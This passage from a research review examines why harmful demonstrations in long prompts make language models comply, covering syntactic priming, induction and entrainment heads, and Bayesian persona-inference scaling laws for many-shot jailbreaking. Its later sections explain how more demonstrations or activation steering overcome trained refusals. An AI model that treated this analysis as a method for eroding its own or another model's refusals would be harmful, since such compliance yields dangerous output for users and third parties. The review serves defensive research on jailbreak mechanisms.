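Pucci and colleagues avoided models with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024) had already found priming in two models with such training, ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller chat model. The study adapted Pickering and Branigan's task. The models first completed a sentence that invited one of the two dative structures, such as the one about the racing driver and the torn overall, and then one that allowed either. Cai and colleagues used 32 pairs of sentences and ran each pair 1,000 times.

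ChatGPT used the prepositional structure in 71 per cent of its second completions when its first had used the same structure, and in 58 per cent when its first had used a double object. For Vicuna, the figures were 81 and 51 per cent. The odds ratios are about 1.8 for ChatGPT and 4.1 for Vicuna. Both models also showed a lexical boost, meaning that priming was stronger when the verb stayed the same.

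So instruction tuning does not eliminate priming. But a trained refusal is harder to shift than a choice between dative constructions, and even an odds ratio of 4.1 would raise the probability of an answer from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. Priming in models accumulates, so hundreds of primes could have a much larger combined effect. However, Cai and colleagues tested one prime at a time and used only harmless sentences.

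In another of their experiments, both models were more likely to associate "post" with work after a sentence about a man who accepted a post in an accountancy firm. When that sentence used "job" instead, the increase was smaller and not statistically reliable. Priming can therefore affect how a model interprets a word, but here the effect depended largely on the same word appearing earlier.

### Conversations with users

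Ordinary dialogue is a harder test of priming, as it was for people. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models replace one of the speakers in written dialogues, radio interviews and film scripts, then compared each model's reply with what the original speaker said at the same point. In 79 per cent of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than people did. Instruction-tuned models repeated more names than base models but generally converged less, perhaps because their training encourages them to add information.

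*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) analysed the grammar of the replies to the everyday dialogues in that collection. It broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and counted how many rules from the human's last turn reappeared in the reply. Instruction-tuned models initially appeared to copy more. The odds that a rule would reappear were 1.56 times as high as for base models, and every instruction-tuned model overlapped with the previous turn more than the original human reply did.

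But the instruction-tuned models' replies also overlapped more with random turns from other conversations, because they contained more grammatical structure of every kind. Once Eberstadt held the number of rules in the reply constant, the instruction-tuned models' odds of reuse were about 40 per cent lower than the base models', and they no longer reused more than people did. All 16 models overlapped more with the real previous turn than with a random one, especially for rarer rules. This looks like priming with an inverse frequency effect, but two turns from one conversation also share a topic, and the comparison cannot separate priming from the effect of a shared topic.

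In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) had copies of GPT-4o discuss what makes a good day, so that the topic stayed the same across conversations. They gave each copy its own speaking style and checked whether grammatical structures one speaker used in the first half of a conversation reappeared in the other speaker's second half. The odds of a match were about 22 per cent higher within a conversation than between conversations. The same method gave a figure of about 26 per cent for telephone calls between people.

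The copies of GPT-4o grew more alike throughout their conversations. Kandra and colleagues avoid calling this priming, partly because they think of human priming as short-lived. They suggest that the model's short-term and long-term adaptation may have the same cause, since the whole conversation stays in its context window. If so, an early demonstration could still influence a model hundreds of exchanges later, when a person would have forgotten its wording.

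Models also adapt to real users. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and found that the models adapted their language more than the users did. It also found that the users adapted about as much as people do to each other.

Some of this adaptation may have causes other than repetition. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) cites work by Frisch and Giulianelli in which models with certain types of persona could come to match a partner's language, so a model's persona may affect how much it converges. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, ChatGPT and Vicuna interpreted and chose words differently depending on who they were talking to. For example, "bonnet" usually means part of a car to a British speaker and a hat to an American. A model that takes the user's nationality into account can choose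 the right meaning even if the conversation has never mentioned cars or hats.

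## Attention heads that repeat the context

Priming experiments measure a model's output, so they can't show what inside the model causes the repetition. Other researchers have looked for the components responsible and switched them off to see whether the repetition stops. Most of this work concerns attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers, each with its own attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total.

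### Induction heads

Some heads, called induction heads, continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a model reads "plum kettle ladder plum". An induction head makes "kettle" more likely to come next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how this works across two layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at "kettle" copies in information about the word just before it. The activations at "kettle" now also record that "plum" came before.
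2. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "plum" compares that word with the information stored at earlier positions. The best match is "kettle", because of the record that "plum" preceded it.
3. The head copies "kettle" from that position to the current one, which raises its probability as the next word.

One layer would not be enough, because at the start nothing stored at "kettle" connects it to "plum".

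Induction heads can repeat a sequence even when its words don't make sense together. To find these heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends, during the repeat, to the token that came next the first time. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that this test found 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights, but only four in models with a separate module for copying.

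Some heads match a sequence of several tokens, rather than a single one, before predicting the next. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found these "n-gram heads" in transformers they trained on artificial languages. In larger models, most heads do a mixture of jobs. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as it read novels. Excluding attention to tokens that heads default to when they have nothing to add, only about 6 per cent of the attention fitted an induction or copying pattern. Yet a few heads, mostly in layers 15 to 22, copied from earlier occurrences of the current word and improved predictions more than any rule that worked without attention.

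In the script about birthday presents, each of the assistant's turns opens with a marker followed by the words "it holds a". When the model reaches the last marker, induction heads could raise the probability of "it", then "holds", then "a". The answer might then get past the point where a refusal would normally begin. But "scarf" followed "a" in the first demonstration, so an induction head would also favour putting a scarf in the red parcel.

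### Copying meanings and tasks

Heads can also copy the meaning of a word without its exact form. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. They found the concept heads by looking at words that a model splits into pieces, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output before the first piece makes the second piece more likely later on, the head is probably carrying the whole word.

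The researchers then disabled each kind of head by replacing the heads' outputs with their average values. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words. Without its concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases, since either kind of head was enough. Two of the three other models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

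With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. It kept the meaning but dropped a phrase and changed the word order. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop, wrote more compact code that did the same thing. So a model can repeat the content of its prompt in different words, and a harmful answer with new wording could still come partly from copying.

Other heads, called "function-vector" heads, carry information about the task. Researchers can record their output while a model reads pairs of antonyms, then add it while the model reads a prompt with no examples to make it produce antonyms there too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads. According to the summary in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), function-vector heads had more effect across twelve models on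 how well the models learned from a few examples, especially in larger models.

Induction heads also contribute to in-context learning. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), removing them lowered performance by up to 20 per cent, usually much more than removing random heads did.

Whether harmful demonstrations prime a model or change its intent depends partly on which kind of head they act through. Token heads would favour the wording of earlier answers, which is close to priming. Function-vector heads might instead represent a task such as "answer whatever the user asks", which is the mildest form of changed intent.

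### Contextual entrainment

An induction head needs a cue, such as the second "plum", but a word can also become more likely in a model's output simply because it appeared in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* introduced the term "contextual entrainment" for this effect. In one of its examples, a model completes "Greece is located on the continent of", and "Asia" becomes more likely if the prompt first mentions that Japan is in Asia, or just contains the word "Asia". Even an irrelevant word such as "promotion" becomes a more likely answer to a question about the colour of mangoes if it appears in the prompt. The study found this effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

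Meaning affects the size of the increase. The false statement that Japan is in Africa raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true statement that Japan is in Asia raised the probability of "Asia". This resembles the inverse frequency effect, since a false statement is usually less expected than a true one.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each head in Llama-3.1-8B an adjustable switch, then searched automatically for a small set whose removal would most favour the correct answer over the distracting word. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 of the 1,024 heads. On new questions about capitals, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens when the prompt contained no distraction, and about 38th when it did. With the distraction still in the prompt but the 36 heads switched off, the word ranked about 1,290th.

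On average, the correct answer still ranked first in all these conditions, although the distraction greatly increased the probability of a wrong answer. Switching off the heads lowered the model's scores by at most about 3 percentage points on tests of arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, most of which included examples in the prompt. This suggests that developers could reduce entrainment without losing much useful in-context learning.

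### Entrainment of whole sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* tested 26 models from seven families. The researchers compared the probability of a sentence as a response to a question when it had already appeared in the prompt with its probability when it had not. For a sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens and a question $q$, the measure is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right],$$

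where $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$. For example, the prompt might say that Paris is part of France and then ask which country Tokyo is in. The measure shows how much more likely the model has become to answer with the sentence about Paris.

In the six models examined most closely, the average was 2.02, which means each token became about 7.5 times as probable. Entrainment probably isn't the only cause. Once the response has begun "Paris is", those words also match the prompt, so induction heads can supply the rest, and the measure combines both effects.

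Entrainment became somewhat weaker as models grew. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 3.91 in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 3.35 in one with 32 billion, but for false statements the effect grew slightly with size. Larger models also gave a bigger boost to sentences that had not appeared in the prompt but were on a similar topic. The researchers conclude that small models depend more on repeating tokens and large ones more on the topic or style of the context.

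In many-shot jailbreaking, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer harmful demonstrations than smaller ones. If these jailbreaks worked mainly through exact repetition, the trend in entrainment would suggest that larger models need more. The growing influence of topic and style fits this result better. But this is only weak evidence against exact repetition, because it compares different models and compares a single sentence with hundreds of exchanges.

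The change in probabilities also affected what models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.4 per cent of factual questions correctly when they were asked alone, but only 44.7 per cent when they followed a true statement about something else. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell from 79.2 to 73.0 per cent. The head-removal experiments mainly use base models, so chat models may be less vulnerable to this kind of distraction than most of those experiments suggest.

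The researchers searched for the responsible heads separately for each of 16 relations, such as which country a city is in. They counted a head as shared if it appeared in at least half of these searches, and 2 to 4 per cent of all heads met this criterion. The table gives averages for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With no heads switched off, accuracy was 77.5 per cent without a distracting sentence and 60.7 per cent with one.

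| Heads switched off | Sentence-level entrainment | Change in accuracy without distraction (points) | Change in accuracy with distraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Heads found for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |

Switching off the shared heads roughly halved entrainment, while switching off random heads made almost no difference, so the effect depends on these particular heads. Switching off the heads found for each relation nearly eliminated entrainment but reduced accuracy more. Switching off the shared heads also reduced accuracy, mostly in base models, and the base version of Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points.

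### Are the heads specific to each relation?

*Llama See, Llama Do* found a different set of heads for each relation and concluded that entrainment heads were specific to the task. If so, heads found with questions about capital cities would reveal little about harmful demonstrations. The sentence-level study found shared heads, which cast doubt on that conclusion, and Zheng and Shi (2026) tested it directly in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*.

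They used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with "Beijing". The prompts covered 19 relations in four groups, including part–whole relations and categories. For each prompt, they calculated a margin $M$, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the distracting one, and then measured how much of the lost margin came back with the heads off:

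$$R = \frac{M_{\text{heads off}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}.$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. In Llama-3.1-8B, 80 heads from a search across all the relations gave an average recovery of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 from 80 heads chosen for each relation separately. Of the 80 heads from the search across all relations, 75 were also selected in at least one of the single-relation searches. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected had almost no effect, with an average recovery of 0.08.

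The heads were still somewhat specialised. Those found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same group and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi describe a shared core with more specialised heads around it, and they found the same broad pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their account fits the evidence better than the original claim, which relied more on how the sets of heads differed than on whether one set worked for other relations.

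Recoveries above 1 suggest that removing these heads pushes the model further towards the correct answer than it was before the distraction. Still, with the shared heads off, the model completed ordinary facts almost as well as before. Turning off the sets for single relations did more damage.

All of these prompts followed fixed templates, and the answers were single tokens. Zheng and Shi also left out cases where the distraction had little effect. They therefore show that some copying heads work across many kinds of fact, but not that the same heads are involved in compliance with harmful requests.

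### False demonstrations

Earlier research on false demonstrations used prompts structured more like many-shot prompts. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of labelled text, then asked them to label a new text. In some prompts all the labels were consistently wrong, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport". The models followed the false pattern more often as the number of examples grew. They chose the label that fitted the pattern more often than the other wrong labels, so they weren't simply getting confused.

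To see where this happened, the researchers converted the activations after each layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. Accuracy was similar with true and false examples until a "critical layer", where accuracy with false examples began to fall. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, this usually happened between layers 13 and 14. Switching off all the attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy with false examples from 37.4 to 47.6 per cent and lowered accuracy with true examples by only about one point, from 65.5 per cent.

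Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads in late layers that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more likely. They chose five of these "false induction heads" using a toy task about plants, sports and animals. Across 14 other datasets, removing the five heads from GPT-J closed on average 38.9 per cent of the gap between its accuracy after true examples and its accuracy after false ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were false, removing the chosen heads closed about 15 per cent of the gap. These heads therefore cause part of the imitation, but other components must also contribute.

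Later work found some of those components and showed that the heads can do more than copy labels. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied sums whose answers were all one too high. Some heads carried the rule "add one" from the examples to a new sum whose answer appeared in none of them. The study also identified two other groups of heads that help process false demonstrations. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* found heads that respond to the demonstrated task but work against the answer it calls for, so the examples can push a model toward that answer and away from it at the same time.

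Following the rule "add one" is more like following a harmful demonstration than copying a label is, because the model has to produce something new. But Halawi and colleagues use "harmful" to describe false answers, and a model doesn't have to overcome any safety training to label a beetroot as a sport.

### The missing jailbreak experiment

No published study appears to have switched off copying heads in a model given harmful demonstrations and measured how often it refused, so the causal link between these heads and many-shot jailbreaking is untested. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that the mechanism of many-shot jailbreaking "remains unexplained". In their theory, attention determines how strongly each part of the prompt changes the model's behaviour, but they measured overall changes in activations and did not test individual heads.

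Other jailbreak studies show that removing a few heads can change whether a model complies. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) removed heads from models that were answering disguised harmful requests, and the models complied less often but still mostly followed harmless instructions. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), removing about 3 per cent of the heads that suppressed refusal cut harmful outputs from reasoning models to below 10 per cent. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) studied another kind of jailbreak and found that removing heads that favour continuing the text lowered the attack success rate, while removing "safety heads" raised it.

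None of these experiments used harmful demonstrations, and the first two did not select heads for copying. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, disguises shifted the models' attention to the added text by about the same amount whether or not the models went on to comply. Finding heads that attend to harmful demonstrations would not be enough, then, to show that those heads cause compliance.

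Copying heads may matter in very long prompts, because Oskin found that models could locate distant text through a word it shared with the question, but rarely through a description of its content. Models given a description found the text 95 per cent of the time when it was near the question, but no more than 16 per cent of the time when it was 32,000 or more tokens away. The earliest demonstrations in a many-shot prompt might therefore act mainly through repeated words, such as the markers that open each turn and the stock phrases after them. But Oskin tested whether a model could retrieve one particular passage, and hundreds of demonstrations could together influence a model even if it retrieved none of them individually.

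A convincing experiment would use harmless text to identify a chat model's copying heads, switch them off, and test the model with and without harmful demonstrations. It would also switch off random heads for comparison, and use harmless examples to test whether the model could still learn from its prompt. If refusals returned only when the copying heads were off, those heads would be part of the reason the model follows harmful demonstrations.

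Restoring refusals by removing heads that repeat the context would favour priming most clearly if those heads copied only exact words. Heads that carry meanings or tasks could also supply the information from which a model infers what kind of assistant it is portraying. Removing them might then restore refusals by hiding the evidence for a different persona.

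## Inferring a persona from examples: the Bayesian account

If a model infers a persona from demonstrations, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, predicts how quickly it should do so. Several teams have compared this prediction with how models' answers change as demonstrations accumulate. Their formulas explain why a model can ignore a few harmful demonstrations but follow a hundred, and why safety training delays the change without preventing it. They provide much less evidence about whether what the model infers is a persona.

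### Prior odds and evidence

Suppose the assistant in the script about birthday presents has one of two personas, a secretive one that keeps the contents of parcels to itself or an indiscreet one that reveals them. Training has made the secretive persona more likely, say by 400 to 1. Suppose the indiscreet persona answers 90 per cent of questions about parcels and the secretive one answers 10 per cent. The indiscreet persona is then nine times as likely to give each answer in the prompt, so each answer multiplies its odds by nine. Its odds start at 1 to 400 and rise to 9 to 400, then 81 to 400, then 729 to 400, which makes it the more likely persona after three demonstrations.

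Let $c$ be the demonstrated persona, $c'$ the alternative and $x$ the demonstrations. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, and the second is the evidence from the demonstrations. If the examples are independent draws, meaning that a persona's answer to one question doesn't depend on its earlier answers, the evidence is a sum with one term per example. Here each answer adds $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

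Log odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$, which traces an S-shaped curve. Going from −6 to −4 raises the probability from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, while going from −1 to 1 raises it from 27 to 73 per cent. The same amount of evidence can therefore have little effect on the probability at first and a large effect later. A model's behaviour could change quite suddenly even though the log odds had been moving steadily.

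Real models often need far more than three demonstrations. In this framework, either their prior is much lower than 1 in 400 or each example is much weaker evidence than in the parcel story.

### Scaling laws for harmful demonstrations

The first formula for many-shot jailbreaking made no assumptions about belief. Anil and colleagues calculated the probability that a model gave to particular harmful responses and took the negative logarithm, so a lower number means a more probable response. With $n$ demonstrations in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

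$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ demonstrations})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches in very long prompts. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and $K$ were zero, quadrupling the number of demonstrations would halve the curve's value.

The team then tracked the curve during ordinary safety training. $C$ rose, so harmful responses started out less likely. But $\alpha$ did not fall, which means the models kept learning from harmful demonstrations as fast as before. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, an attacker could offset a doubling of $C$ with four times as many demonstrations.

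Anil and colleagues also analysed two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads, and both produced power laws, so a power law isn't evidence for inference over copying.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the curve that a Bayesian learner should follow instead. For a demonstrated behaviour and one alternative, the probability of the next demonstrated answer after $n$ examples is

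$$\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,sn+1} + \rho_-P_-^{\,sn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,sn} + \rho_-P_-^{\,sn}}.$$

Here $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated behaviour and the alternative, $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under each, and $s$ is how efficiently the model uses each example. Because $P_+$ is larger than $P_-$, the demonstrated behaviour dominates with enough examples, however small its prior. The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and identical.

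Arora and colleagues first tested this law on small models trained on artificial sequences from five known sources. They fitted each law to the first 5 per cent of a learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law's typical error was 4.9 per cent of the average value, compared with 6.2 per cent for the power law and more for two other formulas. The advantage disappeared when they fitted whole curves. Across seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the average error was 16.3 per cent for the Bayesian law and between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent for the others. Because non-Bayesian formulas fitted equally well, they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

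The Bayesian law has interpretable parameters. Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using harmful requests, three personality tests and harmless tasks. Tuning lowered the prior probability of the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples the model still came to favour them. Arora and colleagues conclude that safety training did not make harmful behaviour harder to learn from examples. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' findings about $C$ and $\alpha$.

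The conclusion may be too simple, though. It comes from one pair of models, and the prior is inferred from the shape of a fitted curve. The tuned model also learned better from examples than the original on most of the datasets, but not on the harmful requests, so its training may have somewhat limited learning from harmful examples. In the artificial experiments, light fine-tuning mainly changed the priors, but heavier fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of the tasks it discouraged. Preference optimisation affected their knowledge of every task, including the one it was meant to encourage.

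### The five persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues described the effects of demonstrations and steering with a single formula, which they tested mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five sets of statements, written to match psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each of 1,000 statements in a set, the prompt asks whether the model would say it, to be answered "Yes" or "No". A psychopathic persona would answer "Yes" to a statement about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants.

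Every demonstration gives the answer that matches the persona. That answer is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would match the persona only half the time.

Their derivation starts from the assumption that each answer a persona fails to predict counts equally against it. All the demonstrated answers match the target persona and contradict the alternative, so the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. In practice models gain less from later examples than from earlier ones. The researchers therefore borrowed the power law and let the $n$th example contribute about $An^{-\alpha}$. Adding up $N$ such contributions gives approximately

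$$\int_0^N An^{-\alpha}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Steering supplies another term. The researchers steered the model at a single layer, using the difference between its average activations for matching and contradicting answers as the direction and $m$ as the multiple. If activations represent a persona as a straight-line direction, steering should change the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a different prior would. The full formula is

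$$\log\text{ odds of the persona} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + am,$$

where $b$ is the prior log odds and $a$ is the strength of the steering effect.

They measured the probability of the matching answer with 25 numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged over 100 random sequences of examples, which gave 725 values per persona. They then fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to these values. To test the formula's predictions, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98.

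The formula also predicted how many demonstrations would make the matching answer more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. It did about as well with Qwen and Gemma models, and with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which matched the personas after only a few demonstrations. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

Steering followed the formula only within limits. Very strong steering broke the model's behaviour, and its answers drifted towards chance even after many demonstrations. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

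### A worked case

In an invented example with a prior of −6, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the log odds are $-6+\sqrt{N}$. The table also shows the effect of steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

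The first 16 examples supply more evidence than the next 20 but change the model's behaviour much less. Steering moves the midpoint from 36 examples to 16. It would raise the probability by less than 2 percentage points on an empty prompt, but raises it by 38 points with 16 examples in place. A developer who tested steering and demonstrations separately could therefore miss how strong their combined effect is.

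In general, the midpoint is

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{b+am}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose safety training lowered the prior log odds from −6 to −12. The midpoint would move from 36 examples to 144. Training could push the midpoint past the end of the context window, but enough examples would still overcome any finite prior log odds, because $\sqrt{N}$ grows without limit. Anil and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, if models do Bayesian inference over their prompts, any behaviour a model is capable of can be elicited by some sufficiently long prompt.

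### Which concept does the model infer?

A correlation of 0.98 is less decisive than it sounds, because the researchers held out steering strengths but never numbers of examples or whole personas. Most of their predictions therefore interpolated between curves the formula had already fitted. The curves were also averages, which would rise smoothly even if the model switched abruptly at a different point in each of 100 sequences. Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than the raw data.

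A better fit wouldn't show what $c$ stands for either. It could be a psychopathic persona, a task such as "answer this quiz as a psychopath would", or the hypothesis "this text repeats a pattern". All three predict the demonstrated answers, so evidence for each could accumulate at the same rate and produce the same curve.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested their formula on a task that involved no persona. They gave models sentences about finance with the sentiment labels systematically swapped, so that the model had to learn which wrong label went with which meaning. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. The researchers offer this as evidence that their account is general. But it also means the formula fits whether or not there is a persona to infer, which is a problem for anyone trying to choose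 between priming and changed intent.

Balancing "Yes" and "No" rules out the crudest form of priming, but not the kind of copying that Halawi and colleagues traced to attention heads that attend to similar earlier examples and repeat their labels. Such heads could produce "Yes" after a statement about manipulating people because "Yes" followed a similar statement earlier in the prompt, so the answer would match the persona even if nothing in the model represented one.

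The same equation can describe priming, with "priming" in place of "evidence" and "trained bias" in place of "prior". An odds ratio multiplies the odds of a structure, so priming adds a fixed amount to the log odds, just as a piece of evidence does. The average odds ratio in humans, 1.67, adds about 0.5. If the effects of successive primes added up in full, twelve primes would raise a response's log odds from −6 to just above zero. There is no evidence that refusals weaken at this rate.

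The steering results are harder to explain as repetition. The steering direction comes from the contrast between answers that match a persona and answers that don't, and it affected behaviour even with no demonstrations in the prompt, so the model must have some internal representation related to the persona's answers. It is less clear whether demonstrations work through that representation. When the researchers recalculated the direction with examples already in the prompt, it changed sharply after the first example and steered the model less effectively than the original direction at the same length. This result, which they found counter-intuitive, fits poorly with the idea that steering and demonstrations both move a single belief, although it could also reflect a flaw in how they calculated the directions.

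### The order of the examples

An ideal learner that treats examples as independent draws adds up the evidence from each, so their order doesn't affect its conclusions. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, note that language models often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. This shows that they aren't exact Bayesian learners of that kind.

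*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) used a related test, which checks for the martingale property. Suppose a learner estimates that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and then imagines more tosses based on that estimate. The imagined tosses contain no new information, so the estimate, averaged over many imagined runs, should stay at 70 per cent. The language models passed this test over short runs, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

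Chlon and colleagues argue that such failures matter only as much as they worsen a model's predictions. They showed 256 random symbols of two kinds to Qwen2.5-7B and compared its prediction for the next one with the ideal Bayesian prediction. The model fell short of the ideal by 0.020 bits, where a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a model twice the size did better. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ideal than to a simple rule based on the frequencies so far, especially after only a few symbols. So models can come close to Bayesian predictions without following Bayes' theorem exactly, at least for strings of random symbols.

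Unlike a string of random symbols, a conversation has a speaker who can change. A learner that allows for this should give more weight to what the assistant said recently. Sensitivity to order is therefore evidence against the assumption that the examples are independent, but not against persona inference itself. It would also give little support to priming over persona inference, since a recent prime could also have more influence than a distant one.

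The factor $N^{1-\alpha}$ also departs from the ideal, in which independent examples of equal strength keep contributing equally. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount because earlier studies had found that models learn more slowly as examples accumulate. One possible reason is that similar examples partly repeat the same information. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, add the evidence from each harmful demonstration and then subtract a penalty for every pair that overlaps.

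Their correction can only be an approximation for short prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, and the penalties eventually outgrow the evidence. If each example added 1 to the log odds and each pair subtracted 0.1, ten examples would add a total of 5.5, but twenty would add only 1.

### From agreeing with statements to carrying out tasks

The persona experiments also do not test refusal, the behaviour that matters most here. The model always chose between "Yes" and "No", and researchers could read its choice from the probability of a single word.

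Results for personality questions may not carry over to harmful requests. Claude 2.0 adopted the demonstrated answers to personality questions almost completely, but Anil and colleagues found that its share of harmful responses to harmful requests was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted treats the probability of the persona as the probability of the persona's answer. This is reasonable for a quiz, where the persona largely determines the answer, but much less reasonable when the answer is a set of harmful instructions, which the model might not know or might get wrong.

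Zhang and colleagues separate the two probabilities. They describe a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode, either of which can produce a harmful answer. If the harmful mode does so with probability $p_h$ and the safe mode with probability $p_s$, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$p_s + (p_h-p_s)\,P(\text{harmful mode}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

With $p_h=0.6$ and $p_s=0.02$, a model that is 90 per cent likely to be in the harmful mode gives a harmful answer only 54 per cent of the time. A low attack success rate is therefore compatible with a large change in the probability that the model is in the harmful mode.

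Zhang and colleagues tested seven models that accept both images and text. The attack success rate rose with the number of harmful demonstrations and with their share of all demonstrations. Both trends fit their theory, but they would also fit priming. A "mode" could just as well be a habit of answering in a certain form as a persona.

### Implicit fine-tuning

Some researchers describe in-context learning as a temporary version of training. Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. In their account, reading examples has the same effect as a few rounds of gradient descent on those examples.

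The idea has support in simple settings. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which transformers trained to fit lines to data could reproduce the results of gradient descent and of ridge regression, which fits a line while discouraging extreme slopes. Ridge regression gives the same answer as Bayesian inference that starts by assuming slopes are probably close to zero. For this task at least, a model's predictions can therefore match both Bayesian inference and an optimisation method.

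A more general version comes from algebra. In each layer of a transformer, attention gathers information from the context and passes a set of activations to a feed-forward network, which multiplies them by its weights. Suppose a weight of 3 receives an activation of 2 without the context and 4 with it. The output is 6 or 12. A weight of 6 would also have produced 12 from the original activation of 2, so a change in the weight can stand in for the context. With a whole matrix of weights $W$, and activations $v$ without the context and $v_C$ with it, the necessary change is

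$$\Delta W = \frac{W(v_C-v)v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

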